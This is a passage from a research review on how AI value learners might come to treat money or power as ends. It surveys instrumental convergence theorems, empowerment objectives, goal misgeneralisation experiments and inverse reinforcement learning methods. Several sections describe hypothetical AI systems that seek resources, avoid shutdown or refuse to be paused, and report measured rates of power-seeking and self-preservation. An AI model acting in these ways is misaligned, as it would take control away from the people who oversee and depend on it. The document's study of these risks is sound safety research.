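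A panel of other language models, which did not know what the sponsor had promised, compared the entries. It preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries were capable of better work, since they produced the preferred entry 76.8 per cent of the time when simply urged to do well. Promising to fund something generally harmful made the entries worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a model will work for what it chose. But none of their outcomes gave the model itself money or power, so they could have missed a want of that kind.

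*SysAdmin* (2026) looked at behaviour instead. It gave models system administration tasks and recorded power-seeking in an average of 1.82 per cent of them. Models acquired more resources than the task called for in 0.87 per cent of cases and acted to preserve themselves in 0.34 per cent. In a control experiment, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power and readily detected it doing so, which makes it less likely that they missed many cases. The low rates are reassuring about these tasks. But the study set out to measure power-seeking as a means, such as taking extra memory to finish a job, which is not evidence that a model values memory for its own sake.

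A better test of whether a model values money as an end would offer it money that it could neither spend nor pass on, much as participants in the chocolate experiment could not take their chocolates home. None of the four studies did this. They provide little evidence that models want wealth or power for themselves, and they weren't designed to rule it out.

### Giving people power without guessing what it is for

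Resources are useful for many goals, so a designer who doubts that a machine can tell means from ends could have it try to increase people's ability to achieve goals in general, and leave the choice of goals to them. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) proposed this approach, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) developed it further.

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. When each action has only one possible outcome, her empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. Suppose the saver with no money can only carry on as before, which gives one outcome and 0 bits. With 3 units she can buy the house, travel for a year, retrain for another job or keep the money, which gives four outcomes and 2 bits. A machine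 that helps her get from 0 to 2 bits is useful whichever of these she wants, and it does not need to know which.

But spending uses up options. Suppose that once she has bought the house, she can only live in it or sell it, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. A machine that managed her money to maximise her empowerment would never buy the house, because doing so would take her from 2 bits to 1. The machine that learned her value function makes the same mistake, but here the designer would have written it into the objective. The proposals largely avoid this as long as the person acts for herself, because the machine can only remove obstacles and she buys the house when she likes. The problem arises if she lets the machine make the purchases, or if it can discourage her from spending.

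The measure also depends on which outcomes the designer counts as different. A choice between 16 colours for the front door is 4 bits, while a choice between a house, a year of travel, a new career and savings is only 2 bits. To say that a career matters more than paint, the designer has to judge what people want, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extend the idea to many people. They treat power as the ability to pursue diverse goals, and propose that AI systems increase total long-term human power, adjusted to penalise inequality and risk. A system with a model of the world can calculate this total by working backwards from the end, or approximate it with reinforcement learning. "Soft" maximisation means that the system favours actions with higher scores without always choosing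 the highest. They tentatively suggest that this might be safer than having the system maximise people's utility directly.

Penalizing inequality is meant to stop a machine from making one person powerful at everyone else's expense. A simplified example, which replaces the original formula with the base-2 logarithm of each person's number of options, shows its effect and its drawback. Suppose the saver could do eight different things with her money, while her neighbour has only one option. Their powers are 3 and 0 bits, for a total of 3. If moving some of her savings to him leaves them with four options each, the total rises to 2 + 2 = 4, so the machine moves the money. If it simply added up the options, it would leave her savings alone, because 8 + 1 is more than 4 + 4. The transfer may be fair, but the saver has not agreed to it, and a machine that makes it is no longer her assistant in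 the ordinary sense.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops the same kind of objective, acknowledges that a system might redistribute power between people, or between the present and the future, much as systems that maximise welfare can. The system might also manipulate what people believe and sometimes refuse to be paused. If the designer gives the future less weight, the system concentrates on goals that people can reach soon, so the saver might have plenty of choices this week but still be without a house in ten years.

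The machine's own power may grow too. One possible side effect is a widening gap between the power of individual people and that of AI systems, though a footnote calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power along with it. A machine that aimed only at human power could therefore end up with a lot of money in its own name. If its estimate of how much this benefited people was wrong, they would need to be able to take the money back, and the machine might refuse to be paused.

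## How a learned resource goal compares with instrumental power-seeking

The best-known argument that AI systems will accumulate resources is that money, energy and information help with almost any goal, so a machine has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal is. This argument does not assume that the machine is mistaken about what people want. Such a machine wants resources as a means, whereas a value learner that has confused means with ends wants them as an end. The two may act alike for a long time, but they respond differently when circumstances change, and there are different reasons to expect each of them.

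### The instrumental convergence thesis

Stephen Omohundro made the argument for instrumental power-seeking in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom held that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final (or terminal) goals in a wide range of situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

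Survival is the clearest example of an instrumental goal, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, as Russell puts it. Keeping its goals unchanged is another. If a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and somebody reprograms it to make as few as possible, there will be fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. Other common examples are gaining resources, information and greater intelligence.

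Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of the thesis. They start with a Markov decision process that has no reward function, and ask what the best plan would look like for most of the reward functions it could have. They understand power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

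power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(state) − r(state)]

V is the value function for the best plan. Turner and colleagues subtract the state's own reward because the agent is already there and cannot influence that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1). If the saver with 3 units can settle into any of four lives (the house, constant travel, a new career or keeping the money), her power is 4/5.

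The theorems start from any reward function and reshuffle it, assigning the same numbers to different states, so they do not require random rewards. Suppose a patient agent can either let someone switch it off or enter a room with two places where it can stay, and these three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the 3 to being off, and the other four make the room the better choice. If the room had 99 places to stay, being off would be best in only 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove that if one branch contains a copy of everything in another, with only the names of the states changed, at least as many reshuffled reward functions favour the first branch as favour the second.

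"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost kills the player, the game ends in a single state that never changes, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. The best plan for most reward functions is therefore to stay alive, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's scoring.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they prove nothing about resources as such. Their proofs cover only perfect plans in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, although the researchers expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

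One of their results suggests that most agents would not hoard. They prove that a patient agent usually won't settle in any one particular state if it could settle in others, and having 3 units in the bank is one particular state. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the saver's four lives. Keeping the money is the best plan in six of them, and in the other 18 she should get the money and then spend it. An agent that seeks money as a means therefore normally spends it.

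### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome, rather than reward collected step by step. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for these outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assigns the outcomes random utilities, using a method that favours none of them.

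Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to move to a position from which it could do everything it can do now and more. If the new position widens its range in every direction, so that whatever it wants becomes a little easier to get, the agent is practically certain to move, even if moving carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. He suggests that extra money, energy or computing power has this effect, though he admits that this is quite idealised. Survival and free information fit the model better. A dead agent can have only one effect on the world, which a living one could usually match by doing nothing, and an agent can always ignore free information.

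Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and is offered either insurance or a lottery ticket. The insurance lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The ticket lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome succeeds every time with the insurance and 5/6 of the time with the ticket. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes succeeds 1/3 of the time with the insurance and 1/2 of the time with the ticket. We cannot say which offer gives an agent more power without knowing its goals.

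The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because such power would be attractive for almost any goal. In a world like today's, even the most powerful people cannot hope for this, and seeking power is usually risky, so Tarsney thinks the thesis might be relatively uninformative about how AI agents will behave. He also leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

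### Two machines that save

We can say more about a machine if we know its goal. Suppose two machines each manage the saver's money, with the same house, rewards and discount factor as in the earlier examples. The house machine has her true reward function, which rewards only moving in. The money machine's daily reward equals the number of units in her account. Both machines send her to work for the first three days, so nobody watching those days could tell them apart. The table shows how they respond to four events.

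| Event | House machine | Money machine |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents give her a house | Has no more reason to earn | Sends her to work the next day |
| The price falls to 1 unit | Buys as soon as she has 1 unit | Keeps earning |
| Her banknotes lose all their value | Stops collecting them | Keeps collecting them |
| A stranger offers 100 units if she puts off buying for a day | Refuses | Accepts |

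The fall in price makes no difference to the money machine, because it has no use for a house at any price. For the house machine, buying with 1 unit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while saving up to 3 units first is worth only 7.29.

The worthless banknotes are the clearest test. In the house machine's calculation, the value of having 3 units falls from 9 to 0, just as the value of cash did when all the restaurants closed. The money machine still gets its reward of 3 a day, like the people who hang on to obsolete coins. This assumes the learner counted banknotes. If it had counted what the notes would buy, the money machine would switch to the new currency and continue as before.

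The house machine turns down the stranger's 100 units because waiting a day would reduce the value of its plan from 9 to 8.1, and the money would buy nothing else that counts toward its goal. The money machine will give up money now for more money later if the delay is short enough. Keeping 3 units forever is worth 30 to it. Lending them for two days and getting back 4 would be worth 40 × 0.81 = 32.4, so it would accept. It would refuse a three-day loan on the same terms, which would be worth only 29.16.

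People who want the house machine to give up its money can therefore offer it what it wanted the money for, whereas the money machine would accept only more money.

The contrast depends on the house machine having a goal it can finish. If its goal were instead to make sure that she never loses the house, more money would always reduce the risk slightly, by paying for repairs, insurance or a lawyer, so the machine might go on earning for the rest of her life. With an open-ended goal like this, a machine that wants money as a means can look very much like one that wants it as an end, and only the way each treats the worthless banknotes would still distinguish them.

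Instrumental convergence also applies to a machine that has learned to value money as an end. It has the usual reasons to avoid being switched off, learn about markets and acquire computing power, because all of these help it get more money. A learned resource goal therefore adds to instrumental power-seeking rather than replacing it.

### Staying on to be nearly off

An AI system may also avoid shutdown because its learner confused means with ends, rather than because it must stay on to finish a task such as fetching coffee. Marklund and colleagues imagine a person whose terminal goal is for an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown, such as saving files and closing programs, are useful to her as means, so a learner that mixes value into reward will give the system some reward for taking them. The system may then stay on to keep collecting that reward.

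The arithmetic is the same as for the cash in the wallet. If shutting down has a reward of 10, which the system can collect only once, and the learner mistakes value for reward, then staying one step away from shutdown forever is worth 90, while shutting down is worth 18. The system would still stay on if she wanted the shutdown more urgently. With a reward of 100, staying one step away would earn 90 a day, for a total of 900, compared with 180 for shutting down.

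Marklund and colleagues say that such a system treats self-preservation as an end in itself. More exactly, its end is to be nearly off, and staying on is a means to that end. A coffee robot has a reason to avoid every step toward shutdown until it has delivered the coffee. The system in this example would instead save its files and close its programs whenever somebody asked, which would look like obedience, but it would not take the last step of shutting down.

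Marklund and colleagues did not test this hypothetical example, but it shows that a learner's mistake can produce the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, even when the person giving the feedback wanted the opposite.

### Keys and chests

An agent can also come to pursue a resource as an end when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a computer game based on an idea Matthew Barnett had proposed three years earlier. A neural network sees the screen and moves a character around randomly generated mazes that contain keys and chests. The character collects a key by touching it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

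During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with ten chests and five keys, for example, every key opens a chest, so an agent that looks for keys and opens the chests it comes across will do very well. Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio for the test, so a maze with ten keys and five chests would have five useless keys.

The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This earned it nothing, and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. As in their other experiments, they got consistent results when they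 repeated the training from different random starting points.

The agent's mistake was what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. It was not an error of reward inference like the one the saver's machine made, because the designers had written the reward function themselves and it rewarded exactly what they wanted. A machine with a faulty reward function scores highly on that function, as the saver's machine did by keeping her money, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

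Both errors can begin with data in which the means and the end appear together. In the training mazes, collecting keys and opening chests went together, so the reward gave the agent little information about which mattered. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to pursue keys because they gave it more frequent feedback than chests did. It then kept collecting keys that were no longer useful, and so failed the test used for the two machines.

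Examples that separate the means from the end can help a great deal. In another of their games, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. Varying the position worked more slowly in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese had always been in the top right corner, so the agent learned to go there, and it kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

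The coin game also showed that it can be hard to find out what an agent's goal is. The agents had two learned parts, a critic that estimates the value of each situation and an actor that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates to being next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The two parts had learned different goals, neither of them the right one. Checking how highly an agent values money may therefore not reveal whether money has become an end for it, because the estimate may not match what the agent does.

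### Useful things that become ends

Money and information are useful for far more tasks than keys are. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers how this might affect a system trained on a great variety of tasks. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, and concerns a fictional system called Agent-3. Agent-3 can do the work of research engineers and learns mainly from automatic scoring of its attempts at games, coding problems and office work.

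Kokotajlo discusses six possibilities, one of which is that Agent-3 ends up with goals that correlated with high scores during training, including convergent goals that have become ends in themselves. Learning important things is often useful, so the system might develop something like curiosity. Accumulating resources is often useful, so it might develop a drive to accumulate them. Repetitive situations are often traps, so it might develop an aversion to sameness, much like boredom. Sotala gives a similar account of how people come to value things that have often led to reward.

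On this view, the instrumental convergence thesis matters for training as well as for a finished agent's behavior. If resources help with most goals, they also help with most training tasks, so a system that seeks resources will tend to score well on nearly all the tasks. Varying the training tasks might then protect less well than it did in the coin game. Placing the coin on the left in some levels quickly shows that running to the right is not the goal. To show the same for money, a task has to make extra money useless or harmful, and few ordinary tasks do this. Designers could add such tasks, as Langosco and colleagues added levels with misplaced coins.

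Kokotajlo also gives reasons for doubt. Convergent goals are quite specific compared with all the other goals that might accompany high scores. The developers' intended goals would also lead to high scores, and it is not obvious why the system would learn a drive for resources instead.

Three people involved in the forecast put the probability that goals of this general type will feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour at 50, 80 and 50 per cent. These estimates cover every goal that merely goes along with reward, such as wanting to see the number on a score counter rise, so they don't measure how likely a drive for resources is. They are also guesses about an imaginary system. The same people gave probabilities of 40, 90 and 80 per cent that Agent-3 will balance several goals against one another, which matters for the objections that follow.

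### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that very little follows from the usefulness of power. Bostrom argues that certain things would help many agents, and concludes that many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may decline something useful because getting it would set back its other goals too much.

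Even if agents pursue power, they may not pursue much of it. To conclude that AI systems threaten humanity, one has to show that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humans if they succeeded. Most people pursue money to some extent, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

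He accepts that AI systems will probably have goals that are wrong in some way. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or if their other goals can easily outweigh that concern. He calls the latter case "rapid swamping".

In Thorstad's view, the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't fill this gap. They prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent already pursuing something catastrophic, but not why it would pursue such a thing. Seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is also compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, since an agent with that goal would want to be in a good position to achieve it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that taking power away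 from humans might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example with the room, if 100 Dreamland states replaced the single off state, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 100 out of every 102 cases. If the counting argument is sound, designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would more plausibly notice that all the states of Dreamland are much the same. But then we also cannot infer that an agent will resist shutdown from the fact that being off is a single state.

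Thorstad's last objection to the theorems is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can imagine him preferring to rob her, or to commit many other crimes against her. The number of such possibilities does not make it any more likely that he would have turned out to be a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign a machine's values at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, noting that some reshuffled reward functions may be more likely to occur in practice than others.

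This objection has much less force against a learned resource goal, because the case for one doesn't depend on such goals being common among all the goals a machine might have. The theorem about comparisons between single steps and the experiment with the keys both describe training that leads to such a goal, and explain why. They may still be poor guides to how people train real systems, but that is a question about evidence, not about how common such goals are.

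### Whether understanding the mistake prevents it

In a separate reply to the keys experiment, Thorstad grants that a simple agent may learn to want keys, but thinks a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to. He tested this on GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best language model available. When he suggested collecting keys without opening chests, it answered that this would be inefficient because the game awards points for chests. He also told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research, and said its goal would be to relieve suffering.

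He overstates the original result when he writes that the agent took to "collecting keys and ignoring chests". Langosco and colleagues report that it sometimes visited chests and usually left only the remaining ones until it had all the keys. The agent's mistake was therefore subtler than the one GPT-4o rejected. Noticing in the middle of a long task that one already has enough keys is harder than seeing that the goal is to open chests.

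More generally, understanding a goal differs from having it. Kokotajlo assumes that Agent-3 will understand human intentions at least as well as people do, but points out that it may not adopt them as its own goals, or may do so only temporarily. Similarly, some smokers can explain why they should stop but keep smoking. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understands the goal, but weaker evidence about how it would play after many rounds of training in which more keys always meant a higher score.

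Some language models have broken rules they had been given, as the two small models did in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's games. The researchers had not trained those models to accumulate anything, but the games show that a written explanation of when to stop may not be enough to make a model stop.

Thorstad's argument is stronger as a claim about training. A network that has only seen mazes may have no concept of "enough keys for the chests", so collecting keys is an easy goal for it to learn. A language model already has concepts such as "what the player is trying to do", which makes the intended goal easier to learn too. Thorstad also expects misgeneralisation to become less likely as systems see a wider range of situations, and the results with misplaced coins support this. To settle whether it holds for resources, researchers would have to train a language model on tasks in which a resource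 is always scarce, then observe what it does when there is more than enough.

### What remains when money is the end

Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what an agent pursues matters less if money is the end. The house machine has a reason to earn only while money helps her get a house. The money machine has a reason to earn even if money isn't useful, so in its case nobody needs to show that usefulness leads to pursuit. His bank example still applies in part, since a man who loves money for its own sake may also refuse to rob a bank because he cares more about not hurting people.

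How far a machine would go remains an open question. A machine can be severely misaligned with one person's wishes without threatening anyone else. The saver's machine did the worst thing it could for its owner by leaving 3 units in a bank account, which nobody else would have noticed.

Whether a resource goal rapidly swamps other considerations depends on what else the reward function contains and how it counts the resource. Suppose a machine has accumulated 1,000 units for its owner, and its reward function includes a penalty of 100 for robbing people. If each unit adds 1 to the reward, the machine will commit a robbery as soon as it can gain more than 100 units. If the reward is instead the natural logarithm of the owner's money, a robbery would have to multiply her 1,000 units by more than e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, to be worth the penalty. With no penalty at all, even the logarithmic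 reward gives the machine a reason to rob someone for a single unit.

A learner may easily end up with the dangerous version. For example, the straight line fitted to the saver's small savings gives the same extra reward for every further unit. An honest person's life also contains few robberies, so the learner would have little evidence about how large the penalty for robbery should be.

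## Inference methods that separate means from ends

The saver in the earlier examples wanted only a house. Another woman with the same job might want a house and also enjoy having money. Let w be the reward a woman gets each day for each unit of money she holds, on top of the reward of 10 for moving in. For the original saver, w is 0. Once a woman has 3 units, keeping them for ever is worth 27w from the next day on, while buying the house is worth 9, so she buys at once if w is below 1/3 and never buys if it is above.

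A woman with a w of 0 and a woman with a w of 0.3 both work for three days and buy on the fourth, so a learner that sees only this can't tell them apart. But if the builder wanted payment ten days before the house was ready, the woman with a w of 0 should still buy, while the other should keep her money. Several methods could help a learner estimate w, although most of their inventors did not have money in mind.

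### Fitting reward and value together

The usual learner gives each state one number, its reward, and has to explain all of a person's choices with it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives each state two numbers, a reward and a value, and estimates both from the same comparisons of short clips. It assumes the look-ahead model, in which the value of a clip's last state counts as well as the rewards before it. The learner starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them step by step to make the person's choices as probable as possible.

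The right pair of clips separates the two numbers. Suppose a woman has 2 units. In clip A she works today and waits tomorrow, and in clip B she waits today and works tomorrow. Both clips end with 3 units, so the value of the last state cancels out. The scores differ only by w, because on the day in between she has 3 units in clip A and 2 in clip B. The woman who wants only a house picks each clip half the time, and the woman with a w of 0.3 picks clip A 57 per cent of the time. A learner that had mistaken the value function for the reward function would predict 71 per cent.

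Telling 57 per cent from 50 would take a few hundred answers. Single-step clips that start from the same state cannot do it at all, because they reveal only values.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works in principle if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines containing the first to the one she imagines containing the second. Then some pair of reward and value functions reproduces all her preferences between clips, and the reward function in any such pair describes her preferences between whole futures. This holds even if her beliefs are false. If she wrongly thinks that a lottery ticket will win her the house tomorrow, the method gives the ticket a high value but no reward,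 whereas the usual learner gave it a reward of 9.

The second axiom requires her to believe that nothing in a clip permanently affects her long-run future, which is easier to accept for a daily routine than for buying a home.

In a test with two simulated people, both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid and stay there. One knew that walls stop the robot. The other believed it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so gave every corner a high value. Each person compared short random clips, and the learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

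Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 and 8, presumably because her choices then depended almost entirely on where a clip ended. Learning sped up again when they showed her only clips that ended on the same square, especially when the values were large. Resources are a hard case for the same reason, since 3 units of money have a value of 9 and perhaps no reward.

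The simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, so the test does not show how well the method would work with real people. The method does tolerate some wrong assumptions. If people count only the reward inside a clip, the learner can set every value to 0 and still find the right rewards. If they judge clips by regret, the method works only when their beliefs are correct. A woman who thinks lottery tickets are a good investment would give lower ratings to clips in which she does not buy one, and the learner would infer that she likes buying tickets.

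The reward also has to depend on something the learner can observe. Van Roy points out that people may keep track of the world in their own way, and their rewards may depend on that rather than on what the learner sees. A woman who enjoys her savings only because they are larger than her brother's gets her reward from a comparison that her bank balance doesn't show.

### Modelling her plans and beliefs

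Comparing clips takes the person effort, but inverse reinforcement learning can use a record of what she does anyway, as long as the designer supplies a model of how the world works. With such a model, the learner can explain why the saver goes to work without adding a reward for money. A reward of 10 for the house is enough, because planning then gives 3 units of money a value of 9.

A value learner needs to model a person's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Bayesian theory of mind, a method from cognitive science, considers combinations of wants and beliefs and weighs them against what the learner already knows. If the learner knows that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably made a mistake.

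A woman saving for a house can appear to value money for its own sake if she is wrong about the price. Suppose the house costs 3 units, and a woman who already has 3 units works for three more days. Suppose also that 90 per cent of women in her position want only the house, the rest want only money, and each woman follows her own best plan on nine days out of ten. The probability of working on all three days is 0.1³, or 0.001, for a house saver who knows the price, and 0.9³, or 0.729, for a woman who wants only money. A learner that assumes the woman knows the price will therefore assign a 99 per cent probability to her wanting only money.

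Now suppose the learner allows a 5 per cent chance that a house saver believes the price is 6 units. A woman with that belief would also have a 0.729 probability of working on all three days, so the learner is now only 68 per cent sure that this woman loves money. The obvious next step is to tell her the price and see whether she buys.

Learners need to allow for bad planning too. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A learner that assumed she planned well, apart from random slips, was very confident after six days that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the learner attributed all her behavior to random slips and returned to roughly its initial beliefs. Another learner, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, never became confident that she didn't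 care. A learner that assumed good planning would make the same mistake about a woman who longs for a house but spends her wages every weekend.

Records of behaviour also tend to include the means without the end. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, an internet company may know that a student read course notes on most days, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship as a result. More often, a learner will have short snapshots of many people, which don't show whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. A bank customer with a balance of 1 unit and another with 3 may both be saving for a house.

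Even a complete record and a correct model of her beliefs may not be enough to tell whether the woman values cash for its own sake. A long record can distinguish a woman who wants cash from one who wants dinner if these are the only two candidates. But if the learner considers every possible reward function and the woman always follows her best plan, every w from 0 up to 1/3 fits the saver's record equally well.

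### Watching her when conditions change

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. The first is representational unidentifiability, which comes from changes of scale, like counting money in cents instead of dollars, and which they think can be ignored. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is serious because the reward functions really differ, but the situation the learner has observed doesn't bring out the difference.

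One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. Sometimes the path goes through square y. The agent may have no interest in y, or it may like y a little and choose a path through y whenever this adds no steps. Both explanations fit everything it does in that maze. If it goes to y instead of x in a new maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y must be an end for it too.

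For the saver, money in the bank is like square y, and a builder can change the maze by asking for payment in advance. The longer she has to wait for the house after paying, the less the purchase is worth to her when she pays, so even a weaker enjoyment of having money can lead her to keep it. With d extra days of waiting, she pays if w is below 10 × 0.9^(d+1) ÷ 27.

| Extra days between paying and moving in | She pays if w is below |
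|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.116 |
| 20 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 0.014 |

If she still pays when the wait is 30 days, money is almost entirely a means for her. If she pays when it is 10 days but not when it is 20, her w is between 0.041 and 0.116. These inferences assume that the wait changes nothing else. For example, a woman who keeps her money because she doesn't trust the builder would appear to value money for its own sake.

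Amin and Singh also work out what an experimenter could learn by changing the agent's environment. In some of their experiments, the agent chooses between two states and stays in the chosen one for ever. Neither state leads to anything else, so the choice depends only on their rewards. For example, the saver might choose between having 3 units that she can never spend and having no money. A knockout tournament of such choices finds the best and the worst state. In the other experiments, the agent chooses between a certain state and a gamble between the best state and the worst, and the experimenter changes the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the saver is indifferent between her unspendable money and a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of the best state, the money is worth 4 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 100 (the best).

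An experimenter can test every state at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. About 20 would be enough for 100 states and 1 per cent accuracy.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's world, and they also tested a weaker version on a simulated grid of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They report that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was effective.

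Their agent always acts optimally, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies one that acts partly at random and chooses better actions more often. This agent's mistakes are informative because it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The woman with a w of 0 loses an expected 0.9 by waiting for a day with 3 units, so under the logistic model she chooses buying over waiting 71 per cent of the time. The woman with a w of 0.3 loses only 0.09 and chooses buying 52 per cent of the time.

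Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of how often the agent takes each action in one setting is compatible with any value function whatever. A simplified version of their formula is

reward(s, a) = A(s, a) + v(s) − γ × v(next state)

Here A is the advantage function, which we can recover from the frequencies, and v can be any function of the state. If v is 0 everywhere, the rewards are the advantages. If v is the saver's true value function, the formula gives a reward of 10 for the house and 0 for everything else. If we then change v for wealth 3 from 9 to 19, the saver gets a reward of −9 for earning her third unit, 1 for each day she keeps the money, and 10 for parting with it, whether she buys the house or gives up on it. All three reward functions predict the same behaviour.

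A learner can rule out the strange woman by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. For the saver, this assumption determines the rewards up to a constant if the learner knows exactly how random her choices are. But the learner then has to infer w from her hesitation, so a woman who needed an extra day to find a lawyer would seem to enjoy having money.

Observing behavior in a second setting is safer. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward function but live in sufficiently different worlds, or discount the future suitably differently, their behavior together determines that function up to a constant. They caution that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)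 gives an exact condition for recovering the reward from two agents, and also covers agents who differ only in how they discount the future.

A learner that uses differences in patience would need to observe a patient and an impatient saver who want the same things, and to know how patient each of them is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined the case where the learner doesn't know how patient the agents are. In a toy problem with two agents, every guess about their discount factors could be paired with a reward function that reproduced the behaviour of both, but about 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

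The theory therefore supports the common-sense idea that we can learn what people want money for by watching what they do when it no longer serves that purpose. Ordinary life rarely provides a complete test, but it more often provides partial ones, such as a gift card about to expire or foreign currency at the end of a holiday. The learner also has to assume that the person's rewards stay the same across situations, which may be false if having money has changed what she enjoys.

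### Storing the reason

Even a learner that knows exactly how much a woman values money may not know what to do when her life changes. De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu, but not that she values the vaccination because of the flu. He proposes storing the reasons as a network of outcomes, linked by the person's beliefs about what causes what. The value of an outcome o is then

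V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + ...

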